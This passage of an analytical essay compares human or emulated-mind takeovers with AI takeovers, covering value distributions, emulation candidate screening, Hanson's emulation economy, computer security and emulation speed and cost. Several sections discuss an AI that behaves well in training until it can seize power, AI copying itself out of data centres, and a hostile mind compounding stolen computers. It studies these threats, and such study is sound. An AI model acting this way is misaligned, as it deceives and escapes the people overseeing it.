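An average person would not take over the world, and perhaps an average AI would not either, so Davidson compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would. This changes the comparison considerably, because we are much less certain about the values of future AI than about those of people.

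A toy example with invented numbers shows how. Give every mind a score for how good its values are. Human scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores have a mean of 1, so AI is better on average, but a spread of 3. Only minds that score below −1 seize power. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the average score of those below a cut-off *c* is

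*μ* − *σ* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve that lies below *z*.

| Group | Mean | Spread | Share that seizes power | Average score of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |
| A better group with the human spread | 1 | 1 | 2% | −1.4 |

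The AI systems that seize power are much worse than the humans who do, even though AI is better on average, because the wide spread among AI systems puts many more of them far down the bad end. If that spread were only about 1.25, the AI systems and humans that seize power would be equally bad. Much of the spread reflects ignorance about what AI systems value, so better ways of finding that out could change the comparison a great deal.

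Humans who seize power may be worse on average than the bell curve implies. Davidson thinks that the people most likely to seize power have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (coldly manipulating others for one's own ends). If a quarter of the human seizers scored −8 and the rest averaged −1.5 as before, the human average would fall to about −3.1, below that of the AI systems. Davidson also argues, more hopefully, that such people often mistreat others to get ahead, and a ruler with nothing left to gain would have less reason to. But Althaus and Baumann describe how Stalin and Mao gave detailed instructions for torture when they were already in power, though neither had the complete security that Davidson imagines.

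Davidson's main objection to his own graph is that it puts the cut-off on the wrong trait. He argues that whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on its restraint, meaning its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its final goals. A mind with excellent goals and no restraint would still have a reason to take over, since it could do more good in charge. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, or willing to accept human correction. It would be weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals, especially if corrigibility is harder to instil than good goals.

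This reply can reverse the result. Suppose instead that the least restrained 16 percent of each group seize power, and that restraint has a correlation of *r* with the goodness of a mind's goals. The human seizers then score about −1.5*r* on average, and the AI seizers about 1 − 4.6*r*. When *r* is zero, the seizers' goals are typical of their groups. The AI seizers score higher on average until *r* reaches about 0.33. At 0.6, the humans average −0.9 and the AI systems −1.7.

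Nobody knows the real correlation, and it may differ between people and AI. In people it may be fairly strong, because someone willing to trample on others usually doesn't care much about them. In AI it depends on whether training that fails to produce restraint also tends not to produce good goals. Davidson thinks this is probably true to some extent, but he treats a takeover as only moderate evidence of bad goals.

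### Familiar human values and alien AI values

The strongest objections to Davidson start from the point that we know roughly what people want, while a future AI might want something no human would recognise as valuable. Davidson doubts this, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both learn. One critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. For example, a system meant to identify tumours may instead learn to identify rulers in the images.

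Another reader pointed out that this example doesn't quite support the critic, because although the system learned the wrong goal, a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic agreed and said that learned goals would probably become harder to put into human terms as systems grew more complex, but admitted having no strong evidence for this. The same reader offered better evidence against Davidson. Researchers have tried replacing a small part of a neural network with a module built to match their plain-language explanation of what that part does, and the replacement often doesn't work. This suggests that at least some of the network's concepts don't quite match human ones.

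A stronger objection questions whether AI is better on average. A sufficiently clever AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour is rewarded, and it could keep behaving well until it was able to take over. Its kindness would then be almost no evidence about its goals. People can hide their intentions too, but we have some idea from history and experiments of what they do once they have power. Someone who accepts this objection already expects the AI's values to be bad, so an AI takeover would hardly change their estimate of those values.

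Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to align AI. One commenter thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to training AI on text, plus a small amount of training on human ratings. But the commenter expected developers to rely much more on rewarding successful outcomes, and thought Davidson would be wrong in that case. Davidson replied that the difficulty of alignment clearly affects how likely a takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. The commenter thought it affects both.

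Critics also argue that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. Once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people. A tyrant may want to be loved or feared, and both require other people. An AI with an arbitrary goal might have no use for people.

One commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them as soldiers, workers and allies. A ruler with obedient machines would not need them, and might even prefer AI companions to human ones. The critic granted that this was possible but still saw a great difference between the outcomes, because people may one day escape a tyranny, whereas extinction is permanent. This seems to be the best reason to prefer even a bad human ruler.

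The case for preferring a human ruler to an AI is weaker if the human is an emulation. Tyrannies often end when the tyrant dies, and an emulation need not die. An emulation's wish for human company doesn't protect biological humans much, because other emulations running at the same speed could provide that company.

Another commenter expected even a terrible human ruler to leave most of the universe alone, because power-hungry people seldom have strong preferences about distant galaxies. People near the ruler would suffer, but life elsewhere might be quite pleasant. Someone replied that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone else should live, and that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would also want the resources of those galaxies.

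### Who would be emulated first

One advantage of emulation over Davidson's scenario is that people could choose whose character to copy. Althaus and Baumann call this an unprecedented opportunity to reduce the influence of malevolent people. They think the first emulations could have great power over the society that followed, so a malevolent person among them could be disastrous. They want projects to screen candidates for dark triad traits and sadism.

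Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, describe how a project might choose whom to upload. They want volunteers from all over the world who are compassionate, content with their lives and not much interested in power. Candidates would be between 21 and 65. The project would reject anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or a diagnosis such as antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder. It would also reject people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, although neither condition is much evidence of whether someone is kind.

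The selection would have three stages. The project would first advertise as widely as it could and collect basic information and a short essay from each applicant. Those who remained would then take a series of personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make rather long and tedious to put off people who were not serious. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, which would let the researchers see how the candidates behaved from day to day and give the candidates time to change their minds.

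Screening would be least likely to catch the best deceivers. Althaus and Baumann point out that the most dangerous people usually have no diagnosis, because they control their impulses well and avoid trouble with the law. They can lie on questionnaires and charm the colleagues a project might ask for references. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but they would need much more research. Researchers would have to develop them partly by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the people who escape diagnosis. Living with the candidates for months would help more than a questionnaire, but a patient manipulator with so much to gain could presumably behave well for that long.

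The last row of the toy table shows what screening might achieve if it raised the candidates' average goodness from 0 to 1 without changing the spread. The share who would seize power falls from 16 percent to 2 percent, a large benefit, but the average score of those who would seize it hardly changes. If the people who got through were mainly skilled liars, they might be worse than those the project turned away.

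Another question is who would volunteer to be emulated. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave personality questionnaires to 1,007 English-speaking adults, who then read a story about a scientist whose tiny robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism approved of the scientist's decision slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18. Narcissism made no difference. The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter, but that link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model. They tested the model with Machiavellianism only afterwards, so another study would need to confirm that link.

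A correlation of 0.18 is small, but it could matter if only the keenest people volunteered. Suppose that both traits follow bell curves and that the volunteers are the 1 percent of people who most approve of uploading. Their average Machiavellianism would be about half a standard deviation above the population average, and about 6 percent of them would score as high as the top 2 percent of the population. This assumes that approving of a fictional scientist predicts wanting to be uploaded, which Laakasuo and colleagues did not test. Still, this estimate gives reason to doubt Eth's expectation that the first emulations would be more ethical than most people. It also makes the tedious personality tests look like a mistake, since they would favour the applicants who most wanted to be uploaded.

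Even a kind and honest person might not be a safe choice to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers will have put far more work into designing and testing their AI than anyone puts into a person. It also doubts that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced. 80,000 Hours warns that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. Screening can only show how candidates behave as ordinary biological people. Operators could test an emulation in staged situations, as developers do with AI, but only after creating it.

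Feygin and colleagues suggest emulating several people at once, preferably a team of AI safety researchers, so that the others could respond if one behaved badly. This would help against one badly chosen person, but it would help less if all of them had passed the same flawed tests, or if they came to agree that biological humans should no longer be in charge.

Someone also has to choose whom to emulate. Feygin and colleagues compare the decision to picking a god, and they reject a popular election, which they think may work for a president only because other institutions limit a president's power. They would like humanity to decide as a global community, but in their process the research team runs every stage. They bar team members and their close relatives from being candidates, mainly so that nobody feels pressure to volunteer. That rule would also stop the researchers from choosing themselves,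 but whoever paid for the project could still insist on a loyal officer or the company's founder. The front-runner in Salamon's arms race, with only four years before its rivals caught up, would have little patience for a worldwide search followed by months of living with the candidates.

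## The view that competition and computer security matter more than origin

Choosing the right person to emulate matters most if one emulation, or a small group, could end up in charge of everyone else. Some writers instead expect many fast minds, none powerful enough to rule the rest. They argue that laws, rivals and secure computers would then protect humans more than the minds' own motives would, so human origin would matter less.

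### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and uses standard economics to work out what would follow. Employers copy their best workers until wages fall close to the cost of running the hardware. Most wages go to copies of about 1,000 very productive people. The typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

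Biological humans lose most of their jobs in this world but live comfortably on its margins. In a talk about the book, Hanson says they retire on rapidly growing investments. They could become very rich and still matter less over time. If their investments doubled every five weeks while the whole economy doubled every four, after one year they would have about 1,350 times their original wealth but only a sixth of their original share of the economy. After two years they would have less than 3 percent of that original share.

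This can work even if emulations don't care about humans, but only if owners keep what they own and no single group of emulations can take over. Hanson mostly assumes both conditions, along with competitive markets and little regulation.

Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last only a year or two. Farming economies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies faster still, while each era had a similar total number of humans. If that pattern continues, the next era will grow very fast and end very soon. A retired human would need to stay solvent for only two years, but a typical emulation would experience those years as 2,000, and human owners would have to keep their property through all the political changes emulations could go through in that time. Few legal systems have protected an idle class of owners for nearly that long. Hanson acknowledges that instability among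 emulations would limit how long slow humans could expect to live.

Hanson devotes little of the book to these humans, so his conclusion that they would be comfortable is much less developed than his account of how emulations would work. The economist Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that only about 2 percent of the book concerns them, and argued that an author who was truly neutral about whether emulations are people would have given them about half.

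Hanson's book also gives reasons to doubt that power would stay divided. He thinks strong central government would be more feasible for emulations than for us, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of trusted people. He expects shifting coalitions of copies to dominate politics in firms and cities, though he and Shulman disagree about whether copies of one person would unite closely enough to defeat all their rivals. He expects fewer small wars but more big ones, and humans living on the margins would have little influence over either.

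Hanson's assumption that de novo AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving plenty of work for the emulations, now looks less plausible too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AI will reach human ability first, and doubts that emulations could compete with AI built for the job. If it is right, AI systems will do most of the work in any such economy, and Hanson's argument is useful mainly if it also holds for them.

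### The same argument for AI systems

Since 2023 Hanson has mostly argued that competition matters more than origin. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems, with customers and the law pushing each supplier to make its systems behave well. He expects the worst failures to resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, and seldom to threaten the rest of the world.

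Hanson accepts that a coalition of AI systems might seize most of humanity's assets, and that most humans might then die. He calls this a "grabby" revolution and says any coalition with enough force could attempt one. For example, working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their savings. Some people think kindness prevents this, and worry that AI might not be kind. Hanson replies that economists give more weight to punishment and social disapproval. People who start one revolution also have to fear becoming the victims of a second.

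He does think origin makes some difference. He calls emulations "far more 'human'" than other AI and says their arrival would undercut many fears about AI. But his main protections, law and fear of the next revolution, work the same way for any mind with something to lose. In a later blog post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he discusses emulations and human-level AI together and denies that either would be likely to exterminate biological humans.

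Today's AI systems have very little to lose, because the law doesn't let them own anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) argue that this probably traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disarming or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic private rights that corporations have, so that they could own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that expected to gain more from trading than from fighting would then have a reason to keep the peace.

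In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi similarly argues that AI systems that owned property would come to rely on the property system. Robbing or killing humans would damage that system, and each AI would have to wonder whether it might be robbed or killed next.

This depends on whether fast minds could rob humans without alarming one another. Colonial settlers often protected one another's property while taking land from people they treated as outside their law. Digital and biological minds are just as easy to tell apart. Fast minds would also do most of their business with each other, so they could exclude humans without losing much trade.

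Emulations may have a better reason than AIs to respect the property of slow owners. In *The Age of Em*, minds become less flexible with experience, so within a few subjective centuries emulations can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. Retirement costs least at slow speeds. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would therefore retire within a few calendar months and become a slow owner of investments, much like a retired human. If it had helped make robbing slow owners normal, it could soon be robbed itself. An AI would have the same reason only if it expected a newer model to replace it and the law let it keep its savings afterwards.

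Even if property is safe, many humans don't have much. Hanson says in his Quillette essay that almost everyone today owns neither AI systems nor the things those systems need. If AI took most jobs suddenly and charity fell short, most humans might starve. He proposes insurance that would pay out in that event from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as computer hardware, energy and land. People would have to buy it, or have someone buy it for them, beforehand.

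### Owning or stealing computing time

Computers are a fast mind's most important resource, because with more hardware it can run more copies and, up to a point, think faster. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Sandberg helped write the 2008 emulation roadmap.

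Proponents of this view consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time. An emulation that wanted to think ten times faster would have to pay for the extra hardware, and its rivals would keep their own hardware. Its budget would limit its speed, and other people could see what it was buying.

If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries. A forum thread about the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, mentions a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". A government in that scenario couldn't rely on its own computers, because a rival's emulations might soon be running on them, and waiting would be dangerous for both sides. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley warned that emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first,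 and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly.

He also explained why stolen computers would be so useful to an emulation. A billionaire who is a poor manager can't easily turn money into an effective organisation, but an emulation could fill new machines with copies of itself, all with the same goal. A thousand times the resources might therefore give it a thousand times the capacity.

A simple model shows how much depends on security. A hostile mind starts with 1,000 machines and uses them each day to capture more, while owners win some back.

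| Machines it captures each day, per 100 it holds | Machines owners win back each day, per 100 it holds | Machines it holds after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 17,400 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.6 million |

The rates are arbitrary, and a real attacker would eventually run out of machines worth taking. But theft compounds unless owners recover machines faster than the mind captures them, in which case it dies out. Speed also helps the attacker, because if owners take two weeks to install a fix, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has 38 subjective years to find computers without it. The mind could then use stolen hardware to run faster, which would help it steal more. Defenders can use fast minds too, so the outcome depends partly on who has the faster ones and partly on how much of the defence still depends on people.

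Whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing the technology would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, because many groups could then have emulations at about the same time without fear of losing their computers. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might be more dangerous, presumably because anyone who could steal computers would also have the software to run on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively think security is achievable, and they favour open science and free software.

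Even if every computer were secure, openness would still spread the partial results that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns about. The paper makes an exception for a world where someone has already discovered the brain's most powerful algorithms but has not finished building an AI with them. An emulation project could then reveal little that was new.

### Why slow processors might be safer

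Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because the first emulations would have to run on slower processors and their effects would be more gradual. People might have years to adjust to emulations that thought at human speed or slower before much faster ones appeared. If the breakthrough came decades later, the first emulation might run very fast from the start.

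Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how large that difference could be. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with its own values for the computing power an emulation needs, the project's budget, the progress of computers, and the dates when scanning and neuroscience would be good enough. In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. He calculated how many human-speed emulations a million dollars' worth of computing could run on that day.

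If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars could run one emulation at most. People would also have plenty of warning, because researchers would already be able to emulate smaller animals and would only be waiting for bigger computers. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough can be sudden, and in the most extreme quarter of those cases a million dollars could run several billion emulations. The same hardware might instead run fewer emulations at enormous speed, to the extent that it could divide up the work of a single brain.

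Hardware came last in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios, but in only 32 percent when he used different data on past computer prices. The other inputs are largely his own guesses. The model is therefore poor evidence about which case is likely, but it shows why the order of discoveries matters.

It also complicates the advice to hurry, because in the model emulation tends to come earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement, and those are the scenarios with sudden jumps. Hurrying is safer if emulation arrives while computers are still barely powerful enough to run it, which an early date alone doesn't ensure.

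Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The initial population of emulations would then be larger, which should make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. But scanning first also makes neuroscience more likely to be the last step, which makes a sudden jump more likely.

AI has changed this argument for emulations. Companies have built huge data centres to train and run AI systems, and those computers will still exist when someone learns to emulate a brain. If emulation takes decades, as the Allen Institute expects, it is no longer realistic to rely on processors being slow.

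### Applying the security test to AI systems

De novo AI has arrived more gradually than the sudden breakthroughs in Sandberg's model. Developers have built larger computers and released stronger systems year after year, so people have had some warning. AI systems raise the same security problem as emulations because they are software that can run on any suitable hardware they gain access to. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that AI systems whose goals differ from ours might try to copy themselves out of the data centre and run independently, or might ask people for legal rights. Escaping would be attractive if computing time were easy to steal. Secure computers and a right to own property would each make asking for rights more attractive.

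AI can help both attackers and defenders. Security researchers already use AI models to look for software flaws so that developers can fix them, but attackers with similar models could exploit the flaws secretly. AI audits could eventually favour defenders, because developers can check software before releasing it and attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed. In the meantime, many old flaws probably remain undiscovered, and installing each fix takes time.

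Breaking into a website would not give an attacker enough computing power for a fast mind, because an ordinary web server would run a large AI model very slowly, if at all. The greater danger is that the attacker could use the server to reach passwords or accounts that control more powerful machines. The security of AI companies' own data centres therefore matters much more for speed-based power than the number of vulnerable websites.

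Software fixes may not be enough to make computers secure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley argued that truly secure computers would require engineers to redesign the hardware from scratch. Attackers can learn secrets by measuring a chip's timing, power use or radio emissions, and computers contain small components whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s. He worried that AI researchers had more incentive to be first than to be secure. He also thought it was an open question whether everyone should use the same well-defended system, which may be very hard to break but exposes everyone if it fails.

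AI systems would also threaten emulations. A contributor to the forum thread on Eckersley and Sandberg's paper pointed out that a capable AI might fairly easily hack or enslave an emulated person. If AI comes first, emulations may need secure computers as much as humans do.

### What competition does to values

Even if computer security held perfectly, competition could still leave little that humans care about. Eckersley suggests that employers might favour emulations that do nothing but work, or that conflict might favour aggressive ones. The emulations most eager to reproduce might also slowly come to own everything without breaking any laws.

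In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala argues that technology will make more and more human traits unnecessary and tempt people to discard them. Anyone who refuses may lose to someone who doesn't. He compares this to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that shed most of its genes in a test tube, where it no longer needed them and shorter strands copied faster. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom goes further, suggesting that if consciousness doesn't help minds earn wages, competition might eventually produce an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

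Emulations that have given up everything except work could take a long time to become common. If they start as one in a million and their growth rate is 10 percent higher than everyone else's, they gain one extra doubling for every ten that the others make. They need about 20 extra doublings to match the others in number. At one doubling every four weeks, that takes more than 15 years, far longer than the whole era Hanson describes. It would happen much sooner if employers replaced entire workforces with copies of the most productive worker, as Hanson expects them to do.

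Part of Hanson's reply is that human minds are hard to reduce to only what is useful. He told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and would keep those desires even when they were no longer useful. In the scenario of *The Age of Em*, brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to make more than limited changes to them. Emulations there work very long hours for low wages, but they still fall in love, and most are glad to exist.

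Hanson also welcomes some of the competitive pressure. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that today's dominant culture is drifting in harmful directions, such as falling birth rates, because it faces too little selection, and that competition among digital minds could correct this. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that natural selection favours caring about descendants even when they are very different from us. He may be right, but people can care about things that natural selection does not favour. Hanson does not promise that humans will remain important, and the Info-Tech Research Group titled its interview with him *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*.

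A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* objected that a hunter-gatherer who saw the modern world would find most of it baffling but would recognise families, love and beauty. The same person would find nothing to care about in a future of spotless, empty houses, which a housekeeping AI's values might produce. Hanson's point about inherited desires is a good answer if the competitors are emulations. It doesn't help with de novo AI because, as he told Horgan, programmers can write a program's desires directly. Today's models learn their desires in training instead, and developers can retrain them whenever different desires would be more profitable.

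## How fast human emulations could run and what the speed would cost

In Salamon's arms race scenario and Hanson's imagined economy, emulations run at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson thinks a million times human speed is possible, and that up to roughly that speed, running an emulation for a subjective year would cost about the same however fast it ran. Physics seems to allow such speeds. But the largest brain simulations today run slower than a living brain, and adding hardware doesn't always make a simulation faster.

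### Where the large speedup factors come from

Signals travel much faster in electronics than in a brain. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, which carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Circuit boards are therefore 1.25 million to 300 million times faster, depending on the fibre, a range Hanson gives as one million to 300 million. If signal travel time limits an emulation's speed, this is the largest possible speedup for a machine the size of a human brain. A machine half as wide could run twice as fast, because its signals would have half as far to go.

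The lower figure is the better guide because an emulation has to deliver every signal on time, and above 1.25 million times human speed, the signals that the brain sends along its fastest fibres would start to arrive late. Engineers could avoid this only by moving the neurons at either end of a fast fibre closer together.

Hanson's second estimate starts from a neuron's reaction time, which is usually at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, more than ten billion times faster. Working out whether a simulated neuron should fire takes many switching steps, but even 10,000 steps would take only 15 billionths of a second, which is again about a million times faster than a real neuron. Hanson thinks 10,000 steps are enough for quite a complex program, as long as many parts of it can run at once.

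Ordinary computers use slower circuits. A processor that runs at three billion cycles per second takes 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) to complete 10,000 cycles, which gives a speedup of about 6,000. But simulators typically recalculate each neuron at least once per millisecond of brain time, so the 10,000 cycles would have to cover 20 or more updates. A speedup of 1,000 therefore looks possible with ordinary chips and efficient programs, while a speedup of a million needs the exotic circuits.

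### How cost rises with speed

An emulation needs about the same amount of calculation for each second of subjective time, however fast it runs, so running ten times faster takes about ten times as many processors. A brain's neurons all work at once, which makes the calculation fairly easy to divide among processors. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson therefore expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, he expects cost to rise proportionally faster than speed, up to a maximum possible speed of perhaps a billion times human speed.

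If Hanson is right, 1,000 days of thinking would cost the same whether an emulation did it in 1,000 days or in one, so anyone with a deadline or a rival would choose to have it done in one.

Running an emulation at half speed cuts its cost by less than half, because it still needs about as much memory. Once memory is the main cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed worth running at. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, at which one subjective second would last more than 300 years.

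The usual objection to cheap speed is that faster chips use disproportionately more power. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

*V*² × *f*,

where *V* is its voltage and *f* is its clock speed. A higher clock speed generally needs a higher voltage. If the two rise together, power grows with the cube of the clock speed, so a chip running twice as fast uses eight times the power and four times the energy for each calculation. It also gives off eight times the heat.

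This objection applies to speeding up each chip, but an owner can instead buy more chips and run them at the same clock speed. Hanson's claim that cost rises in proportion to speed is plausible as long as adding chips keeps making the emulation faster. That stops when the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another, or when the work can't be divided any further. After that, only faster chips would help, and the power penalty would apply in full. Hanson says that energy and cooling could bring the highest economical speed below a million times human speed.

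Short bursts of speed might be an exception. Hanson suggests that hardware able to absorb a lot of heat could run unusually fast for a short time, and that an emulation could also move temporarily to a faster machine. Either would help in a negotiation or emergency, when a few minutes of extra speed could matter more than a year of it.

Hanson expects emulations to pay for different speeds depending on their work. One that controls a small, quick body would need a mind fast enough to keep up with it, while one that mostly talks to humans would run at about human speed. Project teams would speed up when they were racing a competitor, and workers might sleep and relax at very high speed so that they were rarely away from work. He expects the fastest minds at the top of organisations, because leaders gain the most from out-thinking people in an argument. One very fast manager might even fill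 a thousand management jobs.

### How much computing an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how many calculations per second a computer would need to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Nobody knows which level is enough. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in the workshop that led to the roadmap thought three levels were most plausible, and the estimates for those levels are 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ calculations per second.

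The table multiplies the roadmap's estimates by 1,000 and compares them with two kinds of current hardware. The first is an AI accelerator, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. The table assumes it does 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a round figure for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The second is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The processor figures in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) imply that it peaks at about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ high-precision calculations per second.

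| What the emulation models | Calculations per second at human speed | At 1,000 times human speed | Accelerators for 1,000 times | LineShines for 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Individual neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 1 million | 370 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 3.7 million |
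| The chemicals of each cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 3.7 billion |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 100 trillion | 37 billion |

At human speed, still finer models need from 10²⁷ calculations per second up to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these figures debatable order-of-magnitude estimates. Their inputs for individual neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they give, but a factor of ten is small compared with the differences between the rows.

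More recent estimates for simple models are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes between 300,000 and 4 million calculations per second for each neuron. If human neurons needed the same amount, simulating a human brain would take between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, about 1/40 to 1/3 of the roadmap's 10¹⁸.

Suppose that an accelerator costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt, and that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour. The million accelerators in the second row of the table would then cost $30 billion and draw a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. With the purchase spread over five years and electricity added, the total would be $6.4 billion per calendar year. In that year the emulation would experience 1,000 subjective years, at $6.4 million each. At human speed it would need only 1,000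 accelerators, and a subjective year would still cost $6.4 million.

The level of detail could therefore affect the cost as much as speed does. If an emulation had to include the electrical activity within each neuron's branches, running it for one subjective year would cost $64 billion even at human speed, which few organisations could afford.

These prices are also based on chips working at full capacity, which they don't in practice. Feng and colleagues ran a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. It sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, about 1.1 percent of those nodes' peak. A brain simulation mostly looks up connections and passes signals along them, with very little arithmetic at each step. At that efficiency, it would take 90 million accelerators instead of one million.

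### The time signals take

Processors that jointly emulate a brain have to send one another data on which neurons have fired. If they do this once every millisecond of brain time, then the faster the emulation runs, the less real time they have for each exchange.

| Speedup factor | Time between exchanges | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 millisecond | 300 kilometres |
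| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 metres |
| 10,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 centimetres |

Signals on a circuit board travel only half as far. At 1,000 times human speed that is still 150 metres, so the problem would be network equipment rather than the speed of light. On LineShine, a single network hop takes 1.07 microseconds, which is longer than the whole interval. Even if calculation took no time, one hop per exchange would cap the speedup at about 930. Many simulators use steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and exchanging signals at every step would lower the cap to 93.

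At a million times human speed, all the machine's parts would have to be within about 15 centimetres of each other, so it could be no larger than a brain. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that needed no more energy for each subjective second would give off 20 megawatts of heat from a space of little more than a litre. Today's accelerators are far less efficient. On the same assumptions as before, a million-fold emulation in the second row of the table would need a billion of them and draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates.

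The brain's delays make the problem easier. Many signals take several milliseconds to reach their targets, so a simulator need not deliver them by the next time step. Feng and colleagues' software sends the urgent messages first and uses the spare time to bundle the others. In their whole-brain model, the average message had about 76 time steps to arrive, although some had only one. Designers can also put neighbouring neurons on the same processor, so that the most urgent signals travel the shortest distance.

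But this gets harder as the work is divided more finely. If each processor handles a cube of brain tissue and exchanges signals through the cube's faces, cutting the cube into eight smaller ones gives each processor an eighth of the calculation but a quarter of the traffic. Each eightfold increase in processors therefore doubles the communication needed per calculation. If the extra processors also make the machine larger, signals have farther to travel. The limit of 1.25 million applies to a machine the size of a brain. For one a hundred times as wide, or about 15 metres across, the limit falls to 12,500, not counting any delay in the equipment.

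Measurements support Hanson's claim that cost is proportional to speed for large models, but not for small ones. Feng and colleagues gave their whole-brain model four times as many nodes, and it ran about 3.8 times as fast. A model of half a brain ran only 5.7 times as fast with eight times as many nodes, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while they waited for messages.

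In a much smaller model, extra hardware reduced the speed. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a square millimetre of cortex with 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. It ran on AI accelerators that keep all their data next to the processors, with the neurons arranged in groups to reduce unnecessary messages. Four chips ran the model at 22.7 times the speed of living tissue, a record, but eight chips ran it at only 15.6 times. Updating the neurons took the least time of any stage, so doing it with more processors could not make up for the extra communication.

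### How fast brain simulations run today

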